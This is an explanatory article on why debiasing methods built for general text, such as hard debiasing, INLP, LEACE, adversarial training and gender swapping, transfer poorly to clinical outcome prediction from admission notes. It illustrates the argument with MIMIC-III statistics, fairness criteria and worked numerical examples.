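# Debiasing clinical language models: why methods made for general text transfer poorly to outcome prediction

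## The prediction task and the argument

Clinical outcome prediction means using a patient's record to estimate what will happen to the patient or what doctors will find, such as death in hospital, readmission or a diagnosis at discharge. Much of the record is free text, and many of the newer predictors are language models, programs that learn statistical patterns, including prejudices, from large collections of writing. Debiasing methods try to weaken the influence of gender, race, age or another protected characteristic on a model's output. Researchers developed most of them for text in which the characteristic should make no difference, where, for example, a model should not assume that a surgeon is a man.

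In hospital notes, age and sex are associated with real differences in risk, but also with differences that come from prejudice or poor care. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) therefore argued in *What Do You See in this Patient?* that debiasing methods made for general language cannot be applied unchanged to patient characteristics in clinical text.

### From an admission note to a risk

A doctor admitting a patient to intensive care might write something like this (the patient is invented):

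> **Chief complaint:** shortness of breath.
> **Present illness:** 72-year-old woman with three days of worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles. She sleeps upright in a chair.
> **Medical history:** heart attack six years ago, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, hysterectomy.
> **Admission medications:** metformin, lisinopril, furosemide.
> **Physical exam:** blood pressure 98/60, heart rate 112, crackles at both lung bases.
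> **Social history:** widowed, lives alone, stopped smoking at 50.

The headings follow the task that van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues set up in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021). Almost no public collections of admission notes exist, so the team built one from discharge summaries. It kept the sections a doctor would know when the patient arrived and deleted the rest, along with phrases that revealed the outcome, such as "patient deceased". That left 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. About one in ten were for patients who died, and the discharge diagnoses covered 1,266 codes.

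A model of the type they used, built on Google's BERT, first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes at most 512 of them. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Successive layers then adjust each list using the others, so the numbers for "breathlessness" come to depend on the mentions of swollen ankles and crackles. At the end, one list represents the whole note, and a final layer, the classifier, converts it into probabilities. The classifier outputs a single probability when the task is predicting death, say 18 percent, and 1,266 when the task is predicting diagnoses, one per code. The diagnosis probabilities need not add up to 100 percent because a patient can have several conditions. They might include 84 percent for heart failure, 78 for diabetes and 31 for acute kidney failure. The model processes "72" and "woman" in the same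 way as "crackles", and training alone determines how much each token affects the prediction.

Newer systems can work without the separate classifier. The 120-billion-parameter model in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) takes up to 16,000 tokens of a patient's record and a plain-language question about a future event, such as death, and returns a probability. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that large language models with no training on the task now beat BERT-type models trained on it. For death in hospital, the best reached an AUROC of 0.976 against 0.915. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, and guessing scores 0.5.) But the prompts contained discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so the scores probably overstate how well a model could predict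 death at admission. The older admission-note task is still used to test newer models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, draws 1,000 of its test cases from it.

### Embeddings and training

Embeddings can be static or contextual. Static methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed list of numbers. "Black" therefore has the same embedding in "Black man" as in "black stool", a sign of bleeding in the gut, and "white" has the same one in "white woman" as in "white count", the number of white blood cells. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new list for every occurrence of a word, using the words around it. To debias static embeddings, a developer can edit each one once in a table, but a contextual model computes new embeddings for every note. In the invented note, "woman", "she" and "hysterectomy" all indicate the patient's sex.

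Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text, mostly by predicting hidden words. BioBERT continued this pretraining on biomedical research articles. CORe, which van Aken and colleagues built on BioBERT, adds a medical task in which the model learns to tell whether an admission passage and a discharge passage from patient records belong to the same patient. In fine-tuning, developers then use notes with known outcomes to adjust the model to one task.

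On the admission notes, static embeddings predicted death with an AUROC of 0.799, barely above the 0.792 of simple word counts. A fine-tuned BERT reached 0.811 and CORe 0.840. Static embeddings trailed these two models by more on diagnoses, scoring 0.752 against 0.821 for BERT and 0.835 for CORe.

Instead of fine-tuning the pretrained model, developers can also freeze it and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hurtful Words* to measure the bias already in the embeddings. Freezing usually lowers accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the original BERT scored 0.70 for predicting death when frozen and 0.81 when fine-tuned. Bias can enter during pretraining or during training on outcome labels, so a method that debiases the pretrained embeddings doesn't address bias learned later from the labels.

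### MIMIC-III and its limits

Most experiments on clinical debiasing use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adult patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was 65.8, 55.9 percent were male, and hospital mortality was 11.5 percent. A model trained on these records learns from very sick, mostly older people and from one hospital's writing and coding habits. A group's lower mortality in the database may only reflect a different route into intensive care.

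Some groups are also very small. According to *MedEqualizer* (2025), 71.3 percent of the patients are White, 7.6 percent Black, 3.3 percent Hispanic and 2.4 percent Asian, with the remainder under "other" or "unknown". In *See Me, Believe Me*, Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2024) left out patients without a clear race and counted 35,716 White, 4,563 Black, 1,202 Asian and 405 Latino patients, including children. The Latino count is about a third of what the 3.3 percent share implies, probably because entries in the race field often mix race with region of origin and the two teams coded them differently. Dividing the patients further leaves even smaller groups, such as 56 Latina women between childhood and 65. In the training notes for the outcome task, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser found seven mentions of a transgender patient, too few for a model to learn a dependable risk.

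The outcome labels are also flawed. Death labels are fairly reliable, but the diagnosis codes come from the hospital's billing department after the stay. Doctors who reviewed 20 cases for van Aken and colleagues found that in 60 percent of them, the note pointed to a diagnosis or procedure missing from the codes. If doctors or coders overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that matches the codes perfectly will also miss it more often in that group.

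The successor database, MIMIC-IV, is far larger, with about 365,000 people and 94,458 intensive care stays according to *M3*, a paper on querying it in ordinary language. It also covers the emergency department, but its data still come from the same hospital.

### Three criteria of fairness that disagree

Whether a difference between groups counts as bias depends on the criterion. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients either a 60 percent or a 10 percent risk of death, and the ward flags everyone at 60 percent for closer watching.

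| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Died (base rate) | 30 (30%) | 15 (15%) |
| Given a 60% risk and flagged | 40, of whom 24 died | 10, of whom 6 died |
| Given a 10% risk | 60, of whom 6 died | 90, of whom 9 died |
| Share flagged | 40% | 10% |
| True positive rate (deaths flagged) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| False positive rate (survivors flagged) | 16 of 70 (23%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

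Calibration requires that predicted risks match actual death rates within each group, so that among patients given a 60 percent risk, about 60 percent die. This model meets that requirement. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) emphasizes calibration because it applies directly to the risk score. The other common criteria need a threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no predictions, and a hospital may not have one if doctors only use the score to inform their judgment.

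Demographic parity requires the model to flag both groups equally often. The model fails because it flags 40 percent of older patients and 10 percent of younger ones. To raise the younger group's rate to 40 percent, the ward would have to flag 30 more patients at 10 percent risk, 27 of whom will survive. To lower the older group's rate to 10 percent, it would have to withdraw the flag from 30 patients at 60 percent risk, 18 of whom will die. Better prediction would not solve the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A model that flagged exactly the 30 older and 15 younger patients who die would still fail the test.

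Their alternative was equalized odds, which requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to each be the same in both groups. Predictions may still differ between groups, but only because outcomes differ, and a perfect predictor meets the requirement. The invented model fails it because a younger patient who is going to die is half as likely to be flagged as an older patient who is going to die. That is a fair complaint about the model, even though every score is accurate taken at face value.

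No amount of tuning would satisfy calibration and equalized odds together here. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for risk scores in general, using a version of equalized odds in which the average score must match across groups, once for people who have the outcome and once for people who do not. The proof fits the table. Call the average score of survivors *x* and the average score of those who die *y*, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of deaths, so:

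- older patients: 70*x* + 30*y* = 30
- younger patients: 85*x* + 15*y* = 15

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would coincide and have other solutions. With unequal base rates, parity contradicts calibration, and it is compatible with equalized odds only if the model flags people who die no more often than people who live.

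A developer who wants an "unbiased" model therefore has to choose a fairness target, and some debiasing methods implicitly set one. Zhang and colleagues explain that if a note's embedding contains nothing about the patient's group, the prediction cannot depend on the group either, which produces demographic parity. They call parity problematic in healthcare and prioritize the gap in true positive rates, because a missed illness usually does more harm than a false alarm. Deleting the words that name the group is an even weaker method because, as Hardt and colleagues note, other features tend to encode the group redundantly, as "hysterectomy" does in the invented note.

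### The argument, premise by premise

Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser make their case against direct transfer in a single paragraph. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Debiasing methods for general language treat a difference between groups in a model's output as an error.
2. Some differences between groups in clinical outcomes reflect real differences in risk.
3. The methods cannot tell these differences from ones that reflect prejudice or poor data.
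4. So someone with medical knowledge must decide which differences the model should keep.

The claim that general methods treat group differences as errors is true of methods that aim at parity, explicitly or implicitly. It does not hold for equalized odds, which allows predictions to reflect real differences in the outcome. But equalized odds relies on the recorded outcome being correct, and in medicine that record can itself be biased.

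Most people accept that some differences in risk are real, but a single statistic often reflects both biology and neglect. Men make up 58.7 percent of the MIMIC-III patients whose discharge notes mention heart disease, and Zhang and colleagues cite that figure alongside earlier research showing that doctors under-diagnose heart disease in women. Nobody can tell from the notes how much of the gap comes from each cause.

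Debiasing methods cannot tell by themselves which differences between groups are fair and which are unfair, and this argument has mathematical support. Hardt and colleagues showed that two situations can have identical statistics for group, prediction and outcome but differ in how the three depend on each other, so that one may look fair and the other unfair. No test that uses only those statistics can tell the two situations apart. The result does not apply to methods that use further information, for instance about causes.

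The last step of the argument is the weakest. If the statistics are not enough, outside knowledge is needed, but it does not follow that clinicians have that knowledge or agree about it. The paper describes the role of ethnicity in medical decisions as controversial. The profession that would correct the models also wrote the notes, and Andrews and colleagues traced judgmental wording in physicians' notes, such as "claims" for what a patient reports, to the patient's race and age.

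*What Do You See in this Patient?* tested no debiasing method. Its experiments altered the age, gender or ethnicity in a note and recorded how the predictions of three BERT-type models changed. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser left the evaluation of debiasing to later work, along with a feedback loop in which medical professionals would mark patterns as good or bad. Their claim that methods made for general text transfer poorly to outcome prediction was therefore a plausible forecast that they had not tested. Theory offers a partial check, because it gives a lower bound on the error of any predictor that satisfies parity when base rates differ between groups.

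"Transfers poorly" can also mean two things. A method may fail to remove the bias, so that even after debiasing, the model would still underrate heart disease in the invented patient because doctors had overlooked it in women like her. Or a method may remove useful information, so that the model would give her, at age 72, the same rating as a woman of 40 with the same symptoms. A method can have both problems, or neither.

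A single accuracy figure cannot show whether debiasing worked. A method that barely changes the embeddings does not reduce accuracy, so an unchanged AUROC can indicate failure as easily as success. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can hold steady while calibration breaks down in one group. An evaluation of any debiased clinical model therefore has to measure how much of the unwanted difference remains and how much the predictions worsened, both overall and in each group.

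## How debiasing methods for general text work

Debiasing methods for general text start from a judgment about what is relevant. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) reviewed the early methods in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and wrote that in most language tasks, the gender of the people in a text should have little influence on a model's prediction. A model should treat "He went to the park" and "She went to the park" alike. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) defined "protected attributes" as factors "which we deem to be irrelevant to the decision", such as race in a credit rating. Under that definition, age would not be a protected attribute for a model that predicts death in hospital.

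Each method also assumes that the characteristic can be found in a particular place, such as a list of words or one direction in the embedding space.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced hard debiasing in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They used static word2vec embeddings, which were trained on Google News and represent each word by 300 numbers. Arithmetic on these numbers solves analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

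The method first finds a gender direction. It takes ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracts one word's embedding from the other's in each pair. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, to extract the direction that the ten differences mainly share.

The next step neutralizes every word that should carry no gender. With *w* for the word's embedding and *g* for the gender direction, both of length 1, the new embedding is

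*w*′ = (*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*|

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the gender direction were (1, 0), with female words on the positive side. If "nurse" were at (0.6, 0.8), its projection on the gender direction would be (0.6, 0). Subtracting the projection leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by 0.8 to restore the length to 1 gives (0, 1). If "heart disease" were on the male side at (−0.6, 0.8), it would also move to (0, 1). In real embeddings, the other 299 dimensions keep the two terms apart.

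The last step equalizes gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he". Similarity here is calculated by multiplying two words' corresponding numbers and adding the products. If "she" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is at (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity of "nurse" before debiasing is 0.96 to "she" and 0.28 to "he". Equalizing gives "she" and "he" the average of their second numbers, 0.7, and sets their first numbers to 0.71 and −0.71 to keep each embedding's length at 1. The neutralized "nurse" then has a similarity of 0.7 to both.

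Debiasing the real embeddings changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6 percent after, while scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. In a clinical note, debiasing would not change the wording of a sentence such as "72-year-old woman with heart disease", but the embedding of "heart disease" would no longer be closer to "man" than to "woman".

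Race and religion have more than two groups, so in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) replaced word pairs with sets that hold one word per group. They subtracted each set's average from its members and kept several principal directions instead of one. They trained embeddings on Reddit posts from the United States and measured the average distance between group words and stereotypes, where 1 means no association. Hard debiasing for race raised the average distance from 0.892 to 0.925. The word lists came from American studies, and the team warned that they might not suit other countries. The medical senses of "black" and "white" would be a further problem in hospital notes.

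### Which words count as neutral

Hard debiasing exempts words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "queen", and neutralizes the rest. To find the exempt words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched a dictionary for definitions containing words such as "female", "man" or "wife". They checked the results by hand and kept 218 words out of 26,377. A classifier trained on these choices then extended the list to 6,449 of the three million terms in the full set of embeddings. The team counted doubtful cases as neutral.

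The list of 218 words includes "prostate", "prostate cancer", "ovarian cancer", "uterus" and "menopause". These words keep their gender component, and the debiased embeddings still pair ovarian cancer with prostate cancer.

"Eclampsia" (seizures during pregnancy or soon after birth) is not on the list, although by its meaning it belongs with ovarian cancer. A definition that mentions pregnancy but none of the search words would not reach the manual check. The classifier might have added the word later, but it was unreliable in such cases, with an F-score of 0.63 out of 1. The F-score combines how many of the gendered words it found with how many of its finds were right. A clinician could fix such omissions by adding words to the list.

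Exempting the term from neutralization does not solve the problem for "heart disease". Both sexes get it, so it is neutral by definition, and the method removes any gender component from its embedding. In hospital text, that component would mix real differences in risk with underdiagnosis in women, and the method can only keep or remove the two together. The word list sorts terms by meaning, but risk factors depend on frequency, and a term with a neutral meaning can name a disease that is much more common in one sex.

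Bolukbasi and colleagues called the list subjective and wrote that it should ideally suit the application. They allowed that a biased embedding might capture useful statistics in special cases, but their advice was still to "err on the side of neutrality". That advice is sensible for a search engine that ranks job candidates, but neutrality can also harm patients when a model estimates the risk of a heart attack.

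### Bias that survives hard debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that hard debiasing leaves most of the gender information in place. Subtracting the gender direction hardly changes how similar neutral words are to each other. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

In one test, an algorithm sorted the debiased embeddings of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words gendered by definition, into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 biased words recovered the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent before debiasing. Another method, which tries to confine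 gender to a single number during training so that users can discard it, did even worse on the second test, with the classifier reaching 96.5 percent accuracy.

After hard debiasing, a clinical classifier could still learn from prejudiced associations among supposedly neutral words, but it could also still use legitimate differences in risk. Benchmark scores stay steady after hard debiasing, perhaps partly because the method removes so little.

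### INLP and LEACE

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, uses labelled examples instead of word pairs to find the directions it removes. It first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers. The classifier's weights define a direction, and INLP subtracts every embedding's projection on that direction, much as hard debiasing does. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no linear classifier can beat always guessing the larger group. If the first round found the direction (1, 0, 0), an embedding of (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) would become (0, 0.8, 0.5). If the second found (0, 0, 1), it would become (0, 0.8, 0). For a characteristic with two values, each round removes one dimension.

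Removing learned directions from word embeddings over 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for ten directions computed as differences between hand-picked word pairs. But a small neural network, which can combine numbers in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender from the fully treated embeddings 85 percent of the time.

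Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios*. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has from their biography, with its first sentence removed. With frozen BERT embeddings, INLP roughly halved the gap in true positive rates between men and women, from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. With word counts, the gap shrank from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2 to 80.1 percent.

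INLP changes the embedding of a text but not its words. After it is applied to "She graduated from Lehigh University", a linear classifier can no longer predict from the embedding that the person is a woman. In "72-year-old woman, prior hysterectomy, chest pain", INLP would target the information about sex that comes from both "woman" and "hysterectomy", without anyone having to list either word, and it would do so whether or not the patient's sex mattered to the diagnosis.

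In the biography experiments, each round trained its classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. This hides gender within each profession while allowing the mix of professions to differ between men and women. If the outcome were death in hospital, the same approach would hide sex separately among patients who died and patients who survived, which is closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity.

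Another experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues more closely resembles the case of a clinical risk factor. They predicted whether tweets were happy or sad and varied how strongly sentiment correlated with the writer's dialect, which they used as a proxy for race. In the 80 percent condition, 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad tweets were in African American English.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after | Gap in true positive rates before | Gap after |
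|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Removing dialect lowered accuracy by one point when dialect was unrelated to mood, and by 17 points, to 67 percent, when the two were closely linked. Some loss was unavoidable because the model could no longer use dialect as a clue, but 67 percent is well below the 75 percent that a model reached on the balanced data without that clue. Either the projection also removed information about mood, or the network had relied on dialect and learned less about mood. The link in these tweets was artificial, so nobody would want a model to use it, but in a hospital, age can be just as closely tied to the outcome for medical reasons.

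The biographies also limit how much gender information any method can remove without making occupation predictions less accurate. *TaCo* (2023) points out that someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess the person's gender correctly 62 percent of the time. A perfect occupation predictor would therefore reveal gender at least that often, so lowering the rate below 62 percent must introduce errors in predicting occupation.

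INLP's many rounds also damage the embeddings more than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between the groups' average embeddings hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less. *LEACE* (2023) then derived the smallest edit that prevents every linear classifier from beating a constant guess. The derivation starts from the fact that this happens if and only if all groups have the same average embedding.

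LEACE first "whitens" the embeddings, stretching and rotating them until their numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. It projects out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, then reverses the whitening. For an embedding *x*, with *m* the overall average, *W* the whitening step, *W*⁺ its reversal and *P* the projection onto the directions to remove, the result is

*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

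The whitening matters when an embedding's numbers are correlated. Suppose that the two numbers in the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), average zero across all texts, have equal variance and have a correlation of 0.5, and that men and women differ on average only in the first. Plain subtraction gives (0, 0.8). LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second, which gives (0.4, 0.8). This prediction has the same average for men and women because the second number does.

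On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but brought the gap back up to 0.158. Hiding gender from every linear classifier therefore doesn't guarantee similar true positive rates.

INLP and LEACE both assume that the characteristic lies in a linear subspace, a limited set of directions. This suits a frozen model with a linear classifier on top, but it suits a fine-tuned network less well because later layers can pick up nonlinear traces of the characteristic. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure that edits the embeddings at every layer in turn. INLP removes so many dimensions that applying it to several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

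### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about a protected characteristic, such as race, while the model itself is being trained. In Elazar and Goldberg's version, an encoder turns a text into an embedding, and a classifier predicts the answer from it. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the protected characteristic from the same embedding. Training adjusts each weight in the network using a gradient, which shows whether increasing or decreasing that weight would reduce the error. The adversary's own weights are adjusted to improve its predictions. But before the adversary's gradient reaches the encoder, the method multiplies it by a negative number, −λ. This changes the encoder's weights in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse, while the ordinary gradient from the main classifier still improves the answer.

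Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets, again with dialect standing in for race. On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance, so the removal looked complete. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its embeddings. It recovered race 56 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent when they had used no adversary. Using the adversary also lowered sentiment accuracy from 67.4 to 64.7 percent. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the recovery of age barely changed, from 59.4 to 57.3 percent. These results contradict the method's assumption that if the adversary fails, the information is gone.

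This method also leaves the sentences unchanged. Training would push the encoder to give "She is a surgeon" and "He is a surgeon" embeddings that the adversary cannot tell apart, and to do the same for notes about patients aged 72 and 40. If age helps to predict death, the main classifier's gradient preserves information about age while the adversary's removes it. How much of that information remains depends largely on λ, a setting that developers choose by trial and that has no medical meaning.

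### Swapping, deleting and rebalancing

Data-level methods change the model's training data. In these invented examples, each method works as intended on sentences about occupations but causes problems on clinical notes.

| Method | Occupations | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | "The nurse said she was late" gains the copy "The nurse said he was late" | "72-year-old woman, prior hysterectomy, chest pain" gains the copy "72-year-old man, prior hysterectomy, chest pain" |
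| Deleting | "She works as a surgeon" becomes "works as a surgeon" | "72-year-old woman, prior hysterectomy" becomes "prior hysterectomy" |
| Rebalancing | 80 biographies of male surgeons and 20 of female ones become 20 of each | 100 younger patients, of whom 15 died, become 50, of whom 15 died |

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) called gender swapping "counterfactual data augmentation" in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. For each training example, the method adds a copy with every gendered word swapped for its counterpart and the correct answer unchanged. They tested it on coreference resolution, which involves working out, for example, whether "she" refers to the doctor or the patient. Swapping reduced the model's occupational gender bias by 66 percent and barely changed its accuracy, which was 67.4 compared with 67.2 without it. Hard debiasing of the embeddings reduced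 bias by only 32 percent, and combining the two methods reduced it by 83 percent.

Hard debiasing worked poorly when a model trained its own embeddings. It reduced bias by 15 percent in a second coreference model when applied before training, apparently because the model relearned much of what the method had removed. In a model that predicts the next word, debiasing the embeddings after training raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 83 to 1,128. Swapping raised it by less than one point.

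Swapping gendered words while keeping the answer fixed is safe in coreference, because changing "he" to "she" throughout a sentence rarely changes which words refer to the same person or thing. In outcome prediction, it makes sex unrelated to outcome in the training data. For every record of a woman who died, the method adds a copy that describes a man who died, so each outcome appears equally often with male and female words, regardless of the real rates.

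Some of these doubles are absurd. Sun and colleagues warned that blind swapping turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause". Lu and colleagues' swap list pairs "actor" with "actress" and "monk" with "nun" but contains no organs or diseases, so swapping a woman's note could leave "hysterectomy" in a note about a man. Transgender patients aside, no real patient would match that note. Plausible doubles are harder to catch. A note about a 72-year-old man with chest pain looks ordinary, even if it was made from a woman's note and still carries her outcome.

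In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) criticized dictionary swaps for producing ungrammatical text and missing every word outside the list. They instead trained a model to write the altered sentences. A clinical version might learn to remove a hysterectomy when rewriting a woman's note to describe a man, but it would not determine whether the outcome should change too.

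Deleting the words that indicate a characteristic such as gender works only if the remaining words don't also reveal it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from about 397,000 biographies. The profession classifiers stayed about as accurate and the gaps between men and women shrank, but the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each profession. For the classifier that used word counts, the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. The team compared deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender. In a clinical note, the remaining clues are often medical facts such as a hysterectomy, and deleting them removes part of the medical history. Deleting "72-year-old" removes the patient's age, which a doctor would want any model of mortality to consider.

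Rebalancing takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Developers can give each group the same number of examples, which keeps the groups' base rates unchanged and may help a model learn about a small group. They can also give each group the same proportion of each outcome, on the assumption that the recorded difference in base rates should not guide the model. The clinical example in the table equalizes outcomes in this way for the younger patients from the earlier ward example. Dropping 50 of the 85 survivors raises the younger patients' death rate from 15 to 30 percent, the same as the older patients' rate. A model trained on the new mix would tend to overestimate younger patients' risk unless developers recalibrated it on the real population.

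Balancing the data doesn't stop a model from encoding a protected characteristic. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments without an adversary, a classifier could recover race from the sentiment model's embeddings 73.5 percent of the time when race was unevenly spread across happy and sad tweets, and 64.5 percent of the time when it was balanced. Sentiment accuracy was lower on the balanced data, at 67.4 percent against 79.5, because race no longer helped to predict sentiment.

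### Bias scores and fairer decisions

Researchers often judge debiasing by an intrinsic score, which measures associations inside the model instead of errors on a task. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a common score for word embeddings, measures, for example, whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. Such scores take little computation, but they help in choosing a method only if a better score means fairer decisions.

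*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT with fairness on several tasks and in more than one language. It found a positive correlation only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was absent or negative. This may be partly because WEAT and the task tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task tests themselves. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference resolution, but still weak or absent for hate speech detection. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference model's scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences differed by about 0.1.

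Contextual models have a similar problem. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an intrinsic score closely tracked task bias when computed on one dataset but had no correlation with it when computed on another. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that intrinsic tests can disagree with one another and that a score can change without changing the model's behavior. A better association score is therefore weak evidence that a clinical model's predictions are fairer, and it doesn't measure whether the model still uses real risk factors.

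### Recent evaluations

Most of these methods date from 2016 to 2020, and researchers still compare new methods against them. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with gender swapping, INLP and a dozen others. The largest model it tests is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023, which is far smaller than some models now used to predict clinical events.

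Gender swapping has performed best. *FairLangProc* (2025) tested debiased versions of BERT on nine standard language tasks. Every method lowered the average WEAT score, though some raised it on individual tasks. Only swapping and one other method also improved average task performance. According to the paper, swapping can fail when the training text has too few gendered sentences. Clinical notes rarely have that problem, since most mention the patient's sex. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), a context-aware version of swapping beat the standard version on every intrinsic score without making the text less fluent.

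A method that reduces gender bias may not reduce racial bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used small language models that take little compute to train as stand-ins for BERT, and found that debiasing methods affected them and BERT in much the same way. Applying INLP to gender lowered the overall bias score, but applying it to race did not, and also reduced accuracy. Swapping reduced both kinds of bias, gender more strongly, but somewhat lowered performance.

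Debiasing methods can also work differently in another language. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) tested methods developed for English on Maltese models. Swapping worked best in models trained on a single language. Auto-Debias lowered one bias score in single-language models but raised it in multilingual ones. These methods can therefore transfer unevenly even where everyone agrees that gender should make no difference.

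## What mathematical results say about removal

Removing all information about a patient's group from an embedding enforces demographic parity, which forces a model to make mistakes when the groups have different death rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This result applies to every kind of model and to notes of any length or quality.

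### The lower bound

The proof is short. Suppose a share *p* of a group dies and the model flags a share *q*. If 30 of 100 patients die and the model flags 20, it misses at least 10 deaths. If it flags 45, at least 15 of them survive. Either way, the error rate is at least the distance between *p* and *q*. Parity makes *q* the same in both groups, so with base rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |*p*₁ − *q*| + |*p*₂ − *q*| ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|

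The last step holds because going from *p*₁ to *p*₂ by way of *q* cannot be shorter than going directly.

Suppose a model must flag equal numbers of patients from two groups: 100 older patients, of whom 30 die, and 100 younger patients, of whom 5 die. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least 25 percent, so at least one group has an error rate of 12.5 percent or more. The model could reach this minimum total only by knowing who will die and still misclassifying 25 patients. It could flag all 30 older patients who die, along with the 5 younger patients who die and 25 who survive. Or it could flag the 5 younger patients who die and only 5 of the older patients who die, missing the other 25.

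A classifier that always predicts survival also satisfies parity, since it flags nobody. It would be useless on a ward, but its error rates sum to 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, only 0.10 higher than the lowest sum parity allows.

The theorem sets a minimum for the total error but doesn't show how much error parity adds. In the invented ward from earlier, with death rates of 30 and 15 percent, the model was wrong about 22 of 100 older patients and 13 of 100 younger ones. Its total error was therefore 0.35, already far above the bound of 0.15. The way to reach parity with the least added error is to withdraw the flag from 30 older patients, which raises the total by 0.06 to 0.41. If no patient's risk exceeded 50 percent, parity would add no error, because always predicting survival would already be the most accurate yes-or-no rule.

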